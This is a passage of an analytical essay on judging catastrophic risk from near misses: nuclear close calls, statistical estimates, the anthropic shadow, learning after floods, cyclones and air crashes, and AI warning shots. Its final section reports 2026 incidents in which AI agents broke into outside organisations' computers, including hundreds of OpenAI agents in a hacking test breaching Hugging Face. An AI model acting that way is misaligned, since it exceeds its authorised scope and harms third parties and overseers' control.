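A post on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2019) presents the incident as far more dangerous. It describes Petrov as choosing not to notify superiors who believed that the Reagan administration intended to fight a nuclear war. In Podvig's account, however, the superiors received the alarm whatever Petrov did. Podvig's knowledge of the Soviet system makes his version more convincing, but he describes what the procedures required. He admits that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. If the Americans had detected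 a preliminary command, it could also have alarmed them.

If Podvig is right, a mistake by Petrov would have had to get past several other people, and even then the missiles would have stayed in their silos. On B-59, a few exhausted men had the weapon with them and could not consult Moscow. The evidence that one man saved the world is therefore much stronger for Arkhipov than for Petrov, although people often cite the two incidents together as proof of it.

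### Thirteen near misses, or none

A *near miss* is an event that could have led to catastrophe but did not. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) listed 13 near misses between 1962 and 2002 in the Chatham House report *Too Close for Comfort*. They looked for cases in which somebody contemplated using nuclear weapons and nearly did so because of misjudgement or misperception. They left out accidents with weapons and losses of nuclear material. They also left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 because they thought deliberate strategy had driven it.

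| Period | Cases on the list |
|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis and its aftermath, 1962 | The Soviet submarines; British nuclear forces on alert; the American confrontation with the Soviet Union on 27 October; a false warning linked to the spy Oleg Penkovsky |
| Rest of the Cold War | The Arab–Israeli war of 1973; an American exercise tape mistaken for an attack in 1979; a faulty American computer chip in 1980; Petrov's alarm; the NATO exercise Able Archer in 1983 |
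| 1991–2002 | The failed Soviet coup of 1991; a Norwegian research rocket that Russia misidentified in 1995; two crises between India and Pakistan |

Lewis and colleagues concluded that the world had been lucky and that individuals had often prevented disaster by disobeying protocol. They acknowledged that secrecy made their list incomplete, especially for China and North Korea. A possible later close call came during the war in Ukraine. The newsletter post *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* quotes William Burns, then director of the CIA, as saying in 2024 that there had been "a genuine risk" of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons in autumn 2022.

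The French strategist Bruno Tertrais reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *“On the brink”—really?* (2017), which examined 25 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents. He found that the people in charge had, with rare exceptions, been prudent and careful, and he denied that luck explained the outcome. He judged that none of the 37 episodes came very close to nuclear war and that some were very far from it.

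Both sides accept that somebody usually acted with caution, but they disagree about whether others in the same position would have done the same. Petrov's judgement was part of a working safeguard if most officers would also have doubted a report of five missiles, but it was luck that he was on duty if most would have confirmed it. Tertrais's longer list supports his case, because caution that recurs in so many episodes probably has a common cause, such as training or fear of the consequences. But even a high average level of caution is poor protection when one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, and his "rare exceptions" could account for most of the risk.

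### What else could have happened

Insurers face a similar problem when they estimate the risk of disasters that have rarely or never happened. Woo (2017), in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, recommends treating history as only one version of what could have happened. For each near miss, an analyst asks what small change would have turned it into a disaster, and how likely that change was.

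Woo's examples include the hijacking of a French airliner in December 1994. The hijackers planned to fly it into the Eiffel Tower, but an informant revealed the plan and French commandos stormed the plane. Woo puts the chance that the informant would have failed at 10% or more. Because the tower was unharmed, airlines and governments didn't change their rules on hijacking. The attacks of 11 September 2001 later used the same method.

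The same questions can help distinguish between the incidents on the Chatham House list. Suppose that on B-59, Savitsky had a 50% chance of getting down the stairs and diving, that if he did, there was a 40% chance he would fire, and that if he fired, there was a 50% chance the Americans would reply with nuclear weapons. The chance of a nuclear exchange would then have been 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%.

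Suppose Petrov had confirmed the attack, each of three higher levels had a 10% chance of believing him, and the leadership had a 10% chance of abandoning its plans and launching before any explosion. The chance of a launch would then be 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. All of these figures are invented. This estimate is too low if the levels were likely to make the same mistake, as they might if they all relied on the same satellites.

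Historians could replace these guesses with better estimates, but they don't agree on a model. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) points out that scholars treat these crises as a group with a shared logic but disagree about what that logic is. The political scientist Andrew Bennett suggests comparing close calls with situations in which leaders could have considered using nuclear weapons but never seriously did. This might show which conditions make their use more likely, and would be less misleading than studying close calls alone.

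### The spread of nuclear weapons

Governments have also tried to reduce the danger by limiting the number of countries with the bomb. In March 1963 President Kennedy said that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1970 there were six, including Israel, which had not declared its weapons, and India became the seventh with its first test in 1974. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

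Kennedy's forecast was a warning in Schubert's sense, because he included the words "unless we are successful". Governments then acted, opening the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear energy. Almost every country has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

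The number of abandoned nuclear weapons programmes depends on what counts as a programme. Roughly 30 countries have at least explored building nuclear weapons, and ten have built them, including South Africa, which later dismantled its six bombs. About two thirds of the 30 therefore stopped before they had a weapon. But only some 15 to 20 made a dedicated effort to build one, and at least half of those succeeded.

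The reasons for stopping varied:

- South Korea and Taiwan gave up under pressure from the United States, which protected them.
- Sweden decided in the 1960s that it would be safer without the bomb.
- Argentina and Brazil ended their rivalry around 1990 and agreed to inspect each other's facilities.
- Inspectors dismantled Iraq's programme after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.
- Libya traded its programme for better relations with the West in 2003.

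Only some of these cases involved outsiders stopping a government that wanted the bomb. Kennedy's figures were also closer to a count of countries that could build one than of countries that would. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, notes that many countries still have this capacity and have not used it. The treaty may have helped keep them from changing their minds, since a government is less likely to want a bomb if it can check that its neighbours have none. This effect is hard to separate from a simple lack of interest.

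Some of the countries that built nuclear weapons also showed restraint. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation* describes how India moved slowly after its 1974 test, while Israel and South Africa did not acknowledge their weapons. Forecasters have often expected new nuclear states to be reckless. *Pessimism and Nostalgia in the Second Nuclear Age* (2019) describes the view that such states would want the weapons mainly for attack and that threats of retaliation would not deter them. So far, none has used nuclear weapons, though India and Pakistan fought in 1999, the year after both tested them.

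Overall, this is better evidence that later actors can be relied on than the near misses are. Governments had decades to work and could see many of the programmes coming. They could also try again after a failure, since one new nuclear state makes the world more dangerous but does not end the effort to stop the next.

### What 81 years can show

By the statistical *rule of three*, if an event has not occurred in *n* trials, its chance per trial is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The 81 years without nuclear war since 1945 therefore give an upper bound of 3/81, or 3.7% a year. If the annual risk were higher, there would have been less than about a 5% chance of going that long without one.

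*Laplace's rule of succession* gives a single estimate instead of a bound. After *s* events in *n* trials, the chance of an event in the next trial is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no nuclear wars in 81 years, that is 1/83, or 1.2% a year. The rule assumes that, before looking at the record, every annual risk from 0% to 100% was equally likely.

The table shows how weakly the record separates different levels of danger.

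| True annual chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 peaceful years | Chance of a war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |

If the annual risk of nuclear war were 1%, the world would get through 81 years without one almost half of the time, and a war in the following century would be more likely than not. Survival so far therefore rules out an extreme risk, but the risk could still be higher than anyone should accept.

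Laplace's figure also depends on the starting assumption and on how 1945 is counted. Jeffreys's prior, another common starting assumption, gives more weight to very low and very high risks and halves the estimate to 0.6%. Counting 1945 as a year with a nuclear war doubles Laplace's figure to 2.4%. The case for leaving 1945 out is that only one country had the bomb, so nobody could retaliate in kind.

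Both rules wrongly assume that the risk is the same every year and that one year's outcome does not affect the next. The risk was surely higher in October 1962 than in October 1995, and governments may have become more careful after each scare. The future may also be more dangerous than the past was on average. *Is there a nuclear world order?* (Hautecouverture, 2026) observes that governments have abandoned most arms control treaties. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

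A clean record is even less useful for proving that a very small risk is small enough. Lewis and colleagues describe a 1955 American army study that set the acceptable annual chance of an accidental nuclear explosion in the United States at 1 in 125 for an atomic bomb and 1 in 100,000 for a hydrogen bomb. By the rule of three, confirming the first limit from experience alone would take 375 years without such an explosion, and the second would take 300,000 years.

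### Adding the near misses

Near misses provide more data than wars that didn't happen, but using them requires an estimate of how dangerous each one was. If each of the 13 incidents on the Chatham House list had an independent 10% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance that all of them would end safely would be 0.9¹³, or about 25%.

| Chance of war in each incident | Chance that all 13 end safely |
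|---|---|
| 1% | 88% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.01% |

The safe outcomes are strong evidence against a 50% chance of war in each incident, but weak evidence against an average risk of 10%. If every incident carried a 10% risk, all 13 would end safely about 25% of the time. The risk could also have differed greatly between incidents. If one had a 50% chance of leading to war and the other twelve had 1% each, all 13 would end safely about 44% of the time.

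The incidents were not fully independent either. Four belong to the Cuban missile crisis or its aftermath, and Kennedy and Khrushchev's wish to avoid war affected more than one of them. Counting these four as one incident leaves ten. If each of the ten had a 10% chance of ending in disaster, the chance that all ten would end safely was 35%.

The discovery of further near misses would suggest that each one was less dangerous than previously thought, not more dangerous, as people often assume. If secret archives contain ten times as many incidents, an average risk of 10% per incident becomes almost impossible, because the chance of 130 safe endings would be about one in 900,000. The 95% upper bound on the average risk would be about 2.3%, compared with 21% for 13 incidents. The total risk consistent with the record would stay about the same but be spread over more incidents.

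The forum post *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* instead uses a ratio from industry, where studies have found 50 to 100 near misses for every accident. It assumes about one near miss a year for global catastrophes of all kinds, and concludes that one could happen within the next 50–100 years. A reader replied with a range of estimates for nuclear war. If each century has 63 years of cold war, with one near miss a year and one war per 100 near misses, the expected number of wars per century is 0.63, which means about a 47% chance of at least one. With a tenth as many near misses and one war per 3,000, the chance is 0.2%. Estimates that differ by a factor of more than 200 are little help, and there is no good reason to expect the industrial ratio to hold for nuclear weapons.

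### Evidence that only survivors can see

An *observation selection effect* distorts evidence because only surviving observers can examine it. Suppose a catastrophe strikes 100 of 1,000 planets with intelligent life and kills everybody on 90 of them. Only 10 of the 910 planets still inhabited would have a catastrophe in their history, so their historians would put the risk at 1.1%, although it was really 10%.

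In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the missing part of the record the *anthropic shadow*. They argued that it hides some of the asteroid impacts, giant eruptions and other events that could have prevented humans from evolving. The effect is strongest for the most destructive events and for recent ones, after which there would have been too little time for intelligent life to evolve again. An earlier paper, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), measures the bias with an "anthropic overconfidence parameter", η. If *P* is the true chance of a catastrophe and *Q* is the chance that observers exist afterwards,

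η = (1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*

The true risk is η times the risk that survivors would infer. In the example with 1,000 planets, *P* and *Q* are both 0.1, so η is 9.1. As *Q* approaches zero, η grows without limit, and a clean record would be useless.

Critics deny that survivors should correct for this. In 2024 the philosopher Teruji Thomas argued that the shadow does not bias estimates of risk the way missing failures bias a study of successful companies. A prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen could never have observed being dead, but would still have good reason to think that the marksmen had meant to miss. Similarly, long survival is more likely if the risk is low, so it is evidence of low risk even though nobody could have observed the alternative.

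Whether survival counts as evidence can greatly change an estimate of risk. Suppose the annual risk of extinction is either 0.1% or 5%, and both seem equally likely at first. The chance of surviving 81 years is 92% in the first case and 1.6% in the second. Treating survival as ordinary evidence lowers the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 1.7%. The probability stays at 50% if survival counts for nothing because only survivors can ask the question.

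The critics' argument seems stronger for the years since 1945, because people alive then could have predicted their chances of survival, and those still living have learned something from the result. The case for a correction is better for disasters before humans existed, when nobody could make a prediction, but philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence.

Another approach is to use evidence that survival cannot distort. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom tried this in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, which deals with events that would destroy a planet or more. They argued that if such events were common, nearly all civilisations would have arisen earlier than ours. They used estimates of when planets formed to calculate that a habitable planet faces at most about one sterilising catastrophe per billion years.

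*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that this does not follow from their assumptions. If catastrophes strike at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years is the same whenever it formed. A high rate would leave fewer inhabited planets, but not a larger share of old ones, so the Earth's age is not evidence about the rate. Craters on the Moon are simpler evidence of how often asteroids strike, since impacts there would not have killed anybody on Earth.

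This problem affects estimates of the risk of nuclear war much less than estimates of the risk of extinction, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. Lewis and colleagues cite research suggesting that the smoke from even a limited war could put up to two billion people at risk of starvation, which would still leave billions to record the war. Even if a war killed half of humanity, and the evidence is weighted by the number of people left to see it, a true risk of 10% would look like 5.3%, not 1.1%. The 81 years without a nuclear war are therefore evidence about most kinds of nuclear war, although 81 years is a short record. The dispute over the anthropic shadow matters mainly for a war that nobody would survive.

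## Whether smaller disasters lead to better protection

Surviving a nuclear scare makes people safer only if it leads them to prevent the next one. A *warning shot* is a smaller disaster or near miss that might prompt protection against a larger one. Many people who expect governments to control advanced AI in time are counting on a warning shot. Researchers have tested whether such events lead to better protection mainly by studying natural disasters.

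A flood or an earthquake can draw attention to a neglected danger, weaken the opponents of reform and give a government a reason to spend money. But rebuilding may use up the money needed for prevention, and officials who fear blame may defend the policies that failed.

### National policy after natural disasters

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, compared these predictions in 85 countries. They measured policy using governments' reports under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a 2005 United Nations plan for reducing disaster risk. Between 2007 and 2015, governments reported up to four times, scoring their own progress from 1 to 5 on each of 22 activities in areas such as early warning, education and emergency preparedness. A country's policy change was its average score for 2011–15 minus its average for 2007–11.

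The disaster data covered 10,976 events between 1970 and 2011. For each country, Nohrstedt and colleagues divided the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses in 2007–11 by the country's own long-term average for each measure. A value of 2 meant twice as bad as usual for that country. Most of the events were used only to calculate these averages, which covered periods of 10, 20, 30 and 40 years.

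About three quarters of the countries reported better policies and a fifth reported worse ones. Countries that had suffered unusually frequent or severe disasters generally improved no more than the others, and if anything slightly less. This remained true after the researchers allowed for income, starting scores and the type of hazard.

Individual countries varied widely. Chile's economic losses were 5.5 times its 30-year average, and it reported the second-largest improvement, 0.85 points. Japan's losses, including from the 2011 tsunami, were 3.4 times its average, and it reported no change. Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* adds that Japan did change its energy policy after the Fukushima nuclear accident, though the scores did not cover this.

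The study's main weakness is that officials scored their own work. Nohrstedt and colleagues argue that governments had little reason to exaggerate, since the scores brought neither rewards nor penalties. But they checked the scores against independent literature for only two countries, those with the largest reported improvements. That check could expose invented reforms but not reforms that other governments had failed to report. Countries that began near the maximum score also had little room to improve, although starting scores did not predict how much countries changed.

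Timing is another problem. If a government suffered a flood in 2008 and reformed its policies by 2010, the reform raised its starting score and so reduced its measured improvement. Other reforms take much longer than eight years. *Risk-based principles for defining and managing water security* gives the example of the Netherlands, where floods killed 1,836 people in 1953. The Dutch responded with the Delta Works, a system of dams and barriers that they completed in 1997.

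With only 85 countries, the study could also miss a modest effect. If the true correlation between disasters and reform were 0.2, a study of this size would fail to find a statistically significant correlation about half the time. The study is still good evidence against a strong general effect.

Comparing each country with its own past also limits what the study can detect. Bangladesh had fewer disasters than usual in 2007–11 but improved by 0.39 points, about twice the average. If a country learns from decades of storms rather than from a few unusually bad years, its disasters will appear to have had no effect.

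### What cities prepare for

*Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022) looks for the same effect at the local level by comparing 673 disasters from 2013–18 with 3,604 protective and environmental measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019.

| Purpose of the measure | Share |
|---|---|
| The same type of disaster as one that had recently struck the region | 47% |
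| Other types of disaster | 17% |
| General preparedness | 16% |
| Other climate, social and environmental aims | 20% |

A city on a river would probably build flood defences even without a recent flood, so the first row may not show that cities learn from experience. Disasters explained little of the variation in how many measures cities took. Larger cities and those in politically stable countries took more, regardless of how many disasters they had suffered.

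The number of deaths generally had no effect on protective measures. Economic losses led to more measures against the same type of disaster, but only in countries with stable politics or with officials chosen on merit. Nearly all the most stable countries were also rich, so wealth may explain this. Nohrstedt and colleagues suggest that costly disasters may mobilise powerful businesses, whereas victims' groups have less influence. Famine victims in Somalia also had less influence.

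Cities in regions with more disasters took fewer measures against other types of hazard. This is a problem for anyone relying on a smaller disaster to prompt protection against a larger one, because the larger one may be of a different kind.

The number of cities makes these results look more certain than they are. The database does not record when a city first adopted a measure, so some measures may be older than the disasters. Half the cities were in high-income countries and only ten were in low-income ones.

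### When the same place floods twice

Governments can adopt good policies on paper and remain just as vulnerable. *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues, 2022) therefore examined whether places suffered less harm from a second flood or drought than from the first. It covered 26 pairs of floods and 19 pairs of droughts, with the events in each pair striking the same area an average of 16 years apart.

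For each pair, they scored how five things had changed between the first event and the second:

- the harm, including money lost, disruption and, for floods, deaths
- the severity of the hazard, such as the amount of rain or the length of the drought
- the number of people and the amount of property exposed
- vulnerability, such as low public awareness or poor emergency planning
- shortcomings in how authorities managed the risk.

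The scores ran from −2 for a large decrease to +2 for a large increase, and a change of more than about half usually counted as large. Many scores required judgement, so several experts reviewed each one.

Vulnerability fell in 80% of the pairs and management improved in 71%. The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how often these changes reduced the harm.

| Severity of the second event | Less harm | About the same | More harm |
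|---|---|---|---|
| Greater than the first (18 pairs) | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Equal or lower (27 pairs) | 18 | 7 | 2 |

The cases in which the two events were about equally severe are the most encouraging. Harm fell in eight of these and rose in only one. The five cases in which the second event was more severe but did about the same harm are also partial successes.

When the second event was much more severe, however, better preparation was not enough. Harm rose in six of the seven such pairs and fell in none. In Malmö in Sweden, a storm in 2014 overwhelmed the sewers and did about €66 million of damage, compared with €6 million in a smaller flood a few years earlier. Cape Town added a dam to its water supply in 2009, after a two-year drought, but the next drought lasted four years and almost emptied the city's reserves.

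Part of the explanation is that dams, sewers and levees work only up to the level their engineers planned for. They can also encourage people to build in dangerous places. Suppose a town floods once every ten years and suffers €10 million of damage each time, an average of €1 million a year. It builds a levee that only a once-in-a-century flood can overtop, and developers then put ten times as much property behind it. The rare flood will now do €100 million of damage, so the average is still €1 million a year, but residents may see no damage for decades before that flood comes.

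The two cases in which a more severe event did less harm were both floods, one on the Danube in Germany and Austria and the other in Barcelona. The Danube's peak flow was 31% higher in 2013 than in 2002, but the damage fell from €4 billion to €2.3 billion. Governments had spent about €3.6 billion on protection between the two floods. In Barcelona, damage fell from €33.6 million in 1995 to €3.5 million in 2018, after the city had spent about €136 million on its drainage system. Both places had also reorganised the agencies responsible and greatly improved warnings and emergency response.

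Barcelona is the weaker example because its new drains may have been tested less severely than the old ones. Sewers overflow when rain arrives faster than they can drain it. The 2018 storm brought more rain than the earlier one, 45 mm compared with 38 mm, but over 21 hours instead of four, so its average intensity was about 2 mm an hour instead of 9.5 mm. Short bursts in 2018 may have been heavier than that average suggests.

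Kreibich and colleagues interpret the improvements as a sign that societies learn from extreme events. But their study had no comparison group of places that avoided the first disaster. Such places may have improved just as much over 16 years because they became richer and forecasting advanced. Worldwide, human vulnerability to floods and droughts fell about 6.5-fold between the 1980s and 2007–16. The two sets of results would be consistent if protection were improving in most places, but no faster in those that disasters have struck.

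### Why near misses can encourage risk

*How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that people often learn the wrong lesson from near misses, even though a near miss reveals a danger without doing the damage. Managers count an event that ended well as a success, even if only chance prevented a failure, and so they feel safer. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same information about past failures but told only one group about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to take a risk.

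*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) reported similar results for hurricanes. People with information about a near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance, both among the general public and among people with a special interest in disasters. In a second study, about whether to evacuate, the effect remained strong when the researchers varied the stated probability of damage.

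The reaction is a mistake because people were given the probability. If a forecaster has already put the chance of damage at 10%, a lucky escape from an earlier storm should not change anyone's decision. A safe outcome is some evidence of low risk when the risk is unknown, as with the 81 years without nuclear war.

Dillon's *Close encounters* argues that a near miss changes how bad people expect a disaster's consequences to be, not how likely they think the disaster is. If evacuating costs $500 and has a 10% chance of preventing a $10,000 loss, the cost-loss rule favors leaving, because the expected saving is $1,000. A family that got through the last storm unharmed might imagine a loss of only $4,000. The expected saving then seems to be $400, so they stay, even though they accept the forecast.

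How people respond to a near miss also depends on how it is described. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when a near miss was presented as a disaster that did not occur, such as a tree falling harmlessly beside a house. Presenting it as a disaster that almost happened, such as a tree crushing an empty car, countered this effect. The pattern held for household evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling, including among experts. Nuclear near misses can be read either way, which is partly why Tertrais and the Chatham House researchers disagree about them.

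AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, reports that people who hear about a frightening near miss are about as likely to take precautions as people who hear about none. If so, frightening near misses don't improve preparedness, and reassuring ones reduce it. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, attribute the reduction to optimism, which rises when people escape without visible damage.

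These experiments mostly asked people what they would do in imaginary situations. Evidence from real evacuations is less worrying. Many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, but the storm struck North Carolina instead. A study described by Dillon found that this unnecessary evacuation had only a minor influence on their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

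### Cyclones in Bangladesh

Bangladesh is one of the clearest examples of a country learning from disasters. Deaths from major cyclones fell sharply between 1970 and 2007, even though the population more than doubled.

| Cyclone | Estimated deaths in what is now Bangladesh |
|---|---|
| Bhola, 1970 | 300,000–500,000 |
| 1991 cyclone | About 140,000 |
| Sidr, 2007 | About 3,400–4,200 |
| Amphan, 2020 | Fewer than 30 |

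Most of the victims in 1970 drowned in the storm surge, seawater that the wind pushed ashore. In 1972 the new country's government and the Red Cross founded the Cyclone Preparedness Programme. Its volunteers, who numbered about 76,000 by 2020, spread warnings with flags and megaphones and help people reach safety. Governments and donors also built raised concrete shelters, many of which serve as schools between storms. Before Amphan, officials evacuated more than two million people.

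There is good evidence that shelters save lives. The epidemiologist Caryn Bern and colleagues surveyed some of the areas that the 1991 cyclone struck. About 22% of people who did not reach a brick or concrete building died, while everyone who reached one survived. People who lived near solid buildings may have been safer in other ways, but that could hardly explain so large a difference.

The table somewhat exaggerates the improvement because the storms were not equally dangerous. Sidr came ashore near low tide, and mangrove forest absorbed part of its surge. But a comparison with Myanmar suggests that luck was not the main reason for the lower toll. Cyclone Nargis killed about 138,000 people there in May 2008, six months after Sidr. Indian forecasters had warned Myanmar's government, but the coast had few shelters and no volunteer network comparable to Bangladesh's.

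Bangladesh's history, however, is discouraging, because the country learned mostly from its largest disasters rather than from the smaller ones before them. Cyclones in 1963 and 1965 each killed more than 10,000 people, but neither led to enough protection to prevent the catastrophe of 1970. Even in 1991, shelters were still so scarce that a cyclone killed about 140,000 people.

### Commercial aviation

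Airlines have learned from much smaller disasters. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimate that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–77. By 2018–22 the rate had fallen about 39-fold, to one in 13.7 million. Better engines and navigation explain part of the decline, but the industry also has an unusually thorough system for studying its failures.

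After a plane crash, investigators recover the flight recorders, work out the causes and publish recommendations. A regulator can then order every airline under its authority to change its equipment or training. Crews and airlines both have an interest in these changes, because crews could die in a crash and airlines could lose customers.

The airline industry had to learn how to use near misses. In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early while approaching an airport near Washington. The aircraft hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. In 1976, NASA therefore began running a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration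 (FAA), the American regulator. Pilots who report their own mistakes usually avoid punishment, and analysts can use the reports to warn the whole industry.

The system still fails sometimes. In October 2018, a faulty sensor caused software on a Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia to push the nose down repeatedly. The crew regained control with the help of an off-duty pilot and flew to their destination, but they left important symptoms out of their report to the mechanics. The next day the same aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. An FAA analysis then projected about 15 further crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The FAA reminded pilots of the emergency procedure but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

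In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners there had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times in just over three years. The FAA had this information but had not closed the helicopter route.

### Conditions for learning

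Bangladesh and the airlines shared three advantages. Cyclones and air accidents happened often enough to keep people's attention and to test each improvement. It was clear why people had died, since crash investigators could identify a failed part and cyclone survivors knew that people had drowned for lack of high ground. Both had organisations whose job was to act on the findings, so reform did not depend on ministers remembering the last disaster.

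Droughts provide a partial test of this explanation. They do harm slowly and through many channels, and relief for one group can hurt another, as when farmers irrigate with water that towns need. If clear causes help, people should learn less from droughts than from floods. Kreibich and colleagues' results fit this prediction. From the first event to the second, harm fell in 15 pairs of floods and rose in 5, but fell in 5 pairs of droughts and rose in 8. Differences in the severity of the second events may account for some of the gap.

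The Netherlands built the Delta Works after a single flood, so frequent disasters are not always necessary for better protection. The country was rich, knew why the dikes had failed, and already had authorities responsible for them. A Dutch commission later recommended a tenfold increase in the standard of protection, although there was little public demand for one. *Risk-based principles for defining and managing water security* calls the economic case for that increase questionable. A permanent organisation can therefore maintain protection without a new disaster, but it may also spend more than the danger justifies.

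These advantages do not guarantee success, as the 737 MAX and the Washington collision show. Learning may also require many failures. If investigators removed 10% of the remaining risk after each crash, 90% of the original risk would remain after the first crash, and it would take about 35 crashes to make flying 39 times safer.

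## How companies and governments have responded to AI incidents

AI companies have had only a few months of incidents to learn from, while airlines had decades of similar experience with crashes. In 2026 several of the companies' AI agents, programs that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of outside organisations. These incidents give researchers a first chance to compare predictions about AI warning shots with what companies and governments did.

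### Predictions about warning shots

Evidence from natural disasters only weakly supports the idea that a limited AI disaster would persuade competitors to put safety first. Countries that had suffered unusually badly from natural disasters reformed no more than others. Many people expect such a "Chernobyl moment" because a visible incident would give voters and ministers an example they can understand, in place of a theoretical argument.

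Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that warning shots will fail. He models two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human mental work. The leader, which deploys first, pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and the leader wins a prize *V*. Otherwise both countries suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

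- Leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe harms both countries equally, so it cancels out when a country compares going first with letting its rival go first. Going first is better whenever *V* is above *I*/*π*, however large *D* is. But a country gains from deploying only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". A country in this region expects to lose by deploying, but to lose even more if its rival goes first.

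The table uses invented figures, with *I* = 10 and an 80% chance that the system is safe.

| Cost of the catastrophe to each country | Prize above which a country races | Prize above which it gains | Prize above which the two gain overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |
| 10,000 | 12.5 | 2,512.5 | 5,012.5 |

A warning shot would change little here. If it convinced both countries that the chance of a safe system was only 40%, the prize above which they would race would rise from 12.5 to 25. But with a catastrophe cost of 1,000, they would gain only if the prize were above 1,525.

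The key assumption is that if one country holds back, the other will certainly deploy, and the chance of disaster will be the same. Suppose instead that there is a 90% chance the rival would deploy, and that each country would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. The racing threshold then rises from 12.5 to 37.5. If the chance is 50%, it rises to 137.5. Fear of catastrophe therefore restrains a country that thinks its rival might also wait. Tan acknowledges an earlier model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. He replies that their players choose before the race starts, whereas his are already in it.

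Developers who think they are more careful than their rivals have another reason to hurry. If a country thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%, letting the rival win adds five percentage points of risk. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000, avoiding that added risk is worth 50, so the country would accept the loss of 10 that going first entails even if the prize were worthless. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, three leading American AI companies.

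Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. He proposes that developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice *D* to close the gap completely, and he admits that nobody could pay that much when the risk is a global catastrophe. Another remedy is to share the prize, though in the example with a cost of 1,000, the follower would need about 49% of the prize.

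*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) warns of a different failure, in which a company completes every safety procedure and still drifts towards disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the phrase "normalization of deviance" to explain the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the rocket seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The paper argues that AI companies face the same pressure to keep to a schedule and the same temptation to treat past success as proof of safety. Warnings may also fail to reach the people who decide, and the companies largely write and enforce their own rules.

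They concede that "consistency is not proof", because companies that are learning could produce the same events. They suggest a partial test. A company that is learning will revise its safety rules after new information about danger, while one that is drifting will loosen them after moves by competitors.

### The incidents and the pauses

The first major revision of an AI company's safety policy in 2026 looks more like drift toward weaker commitments. In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

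Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined it. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

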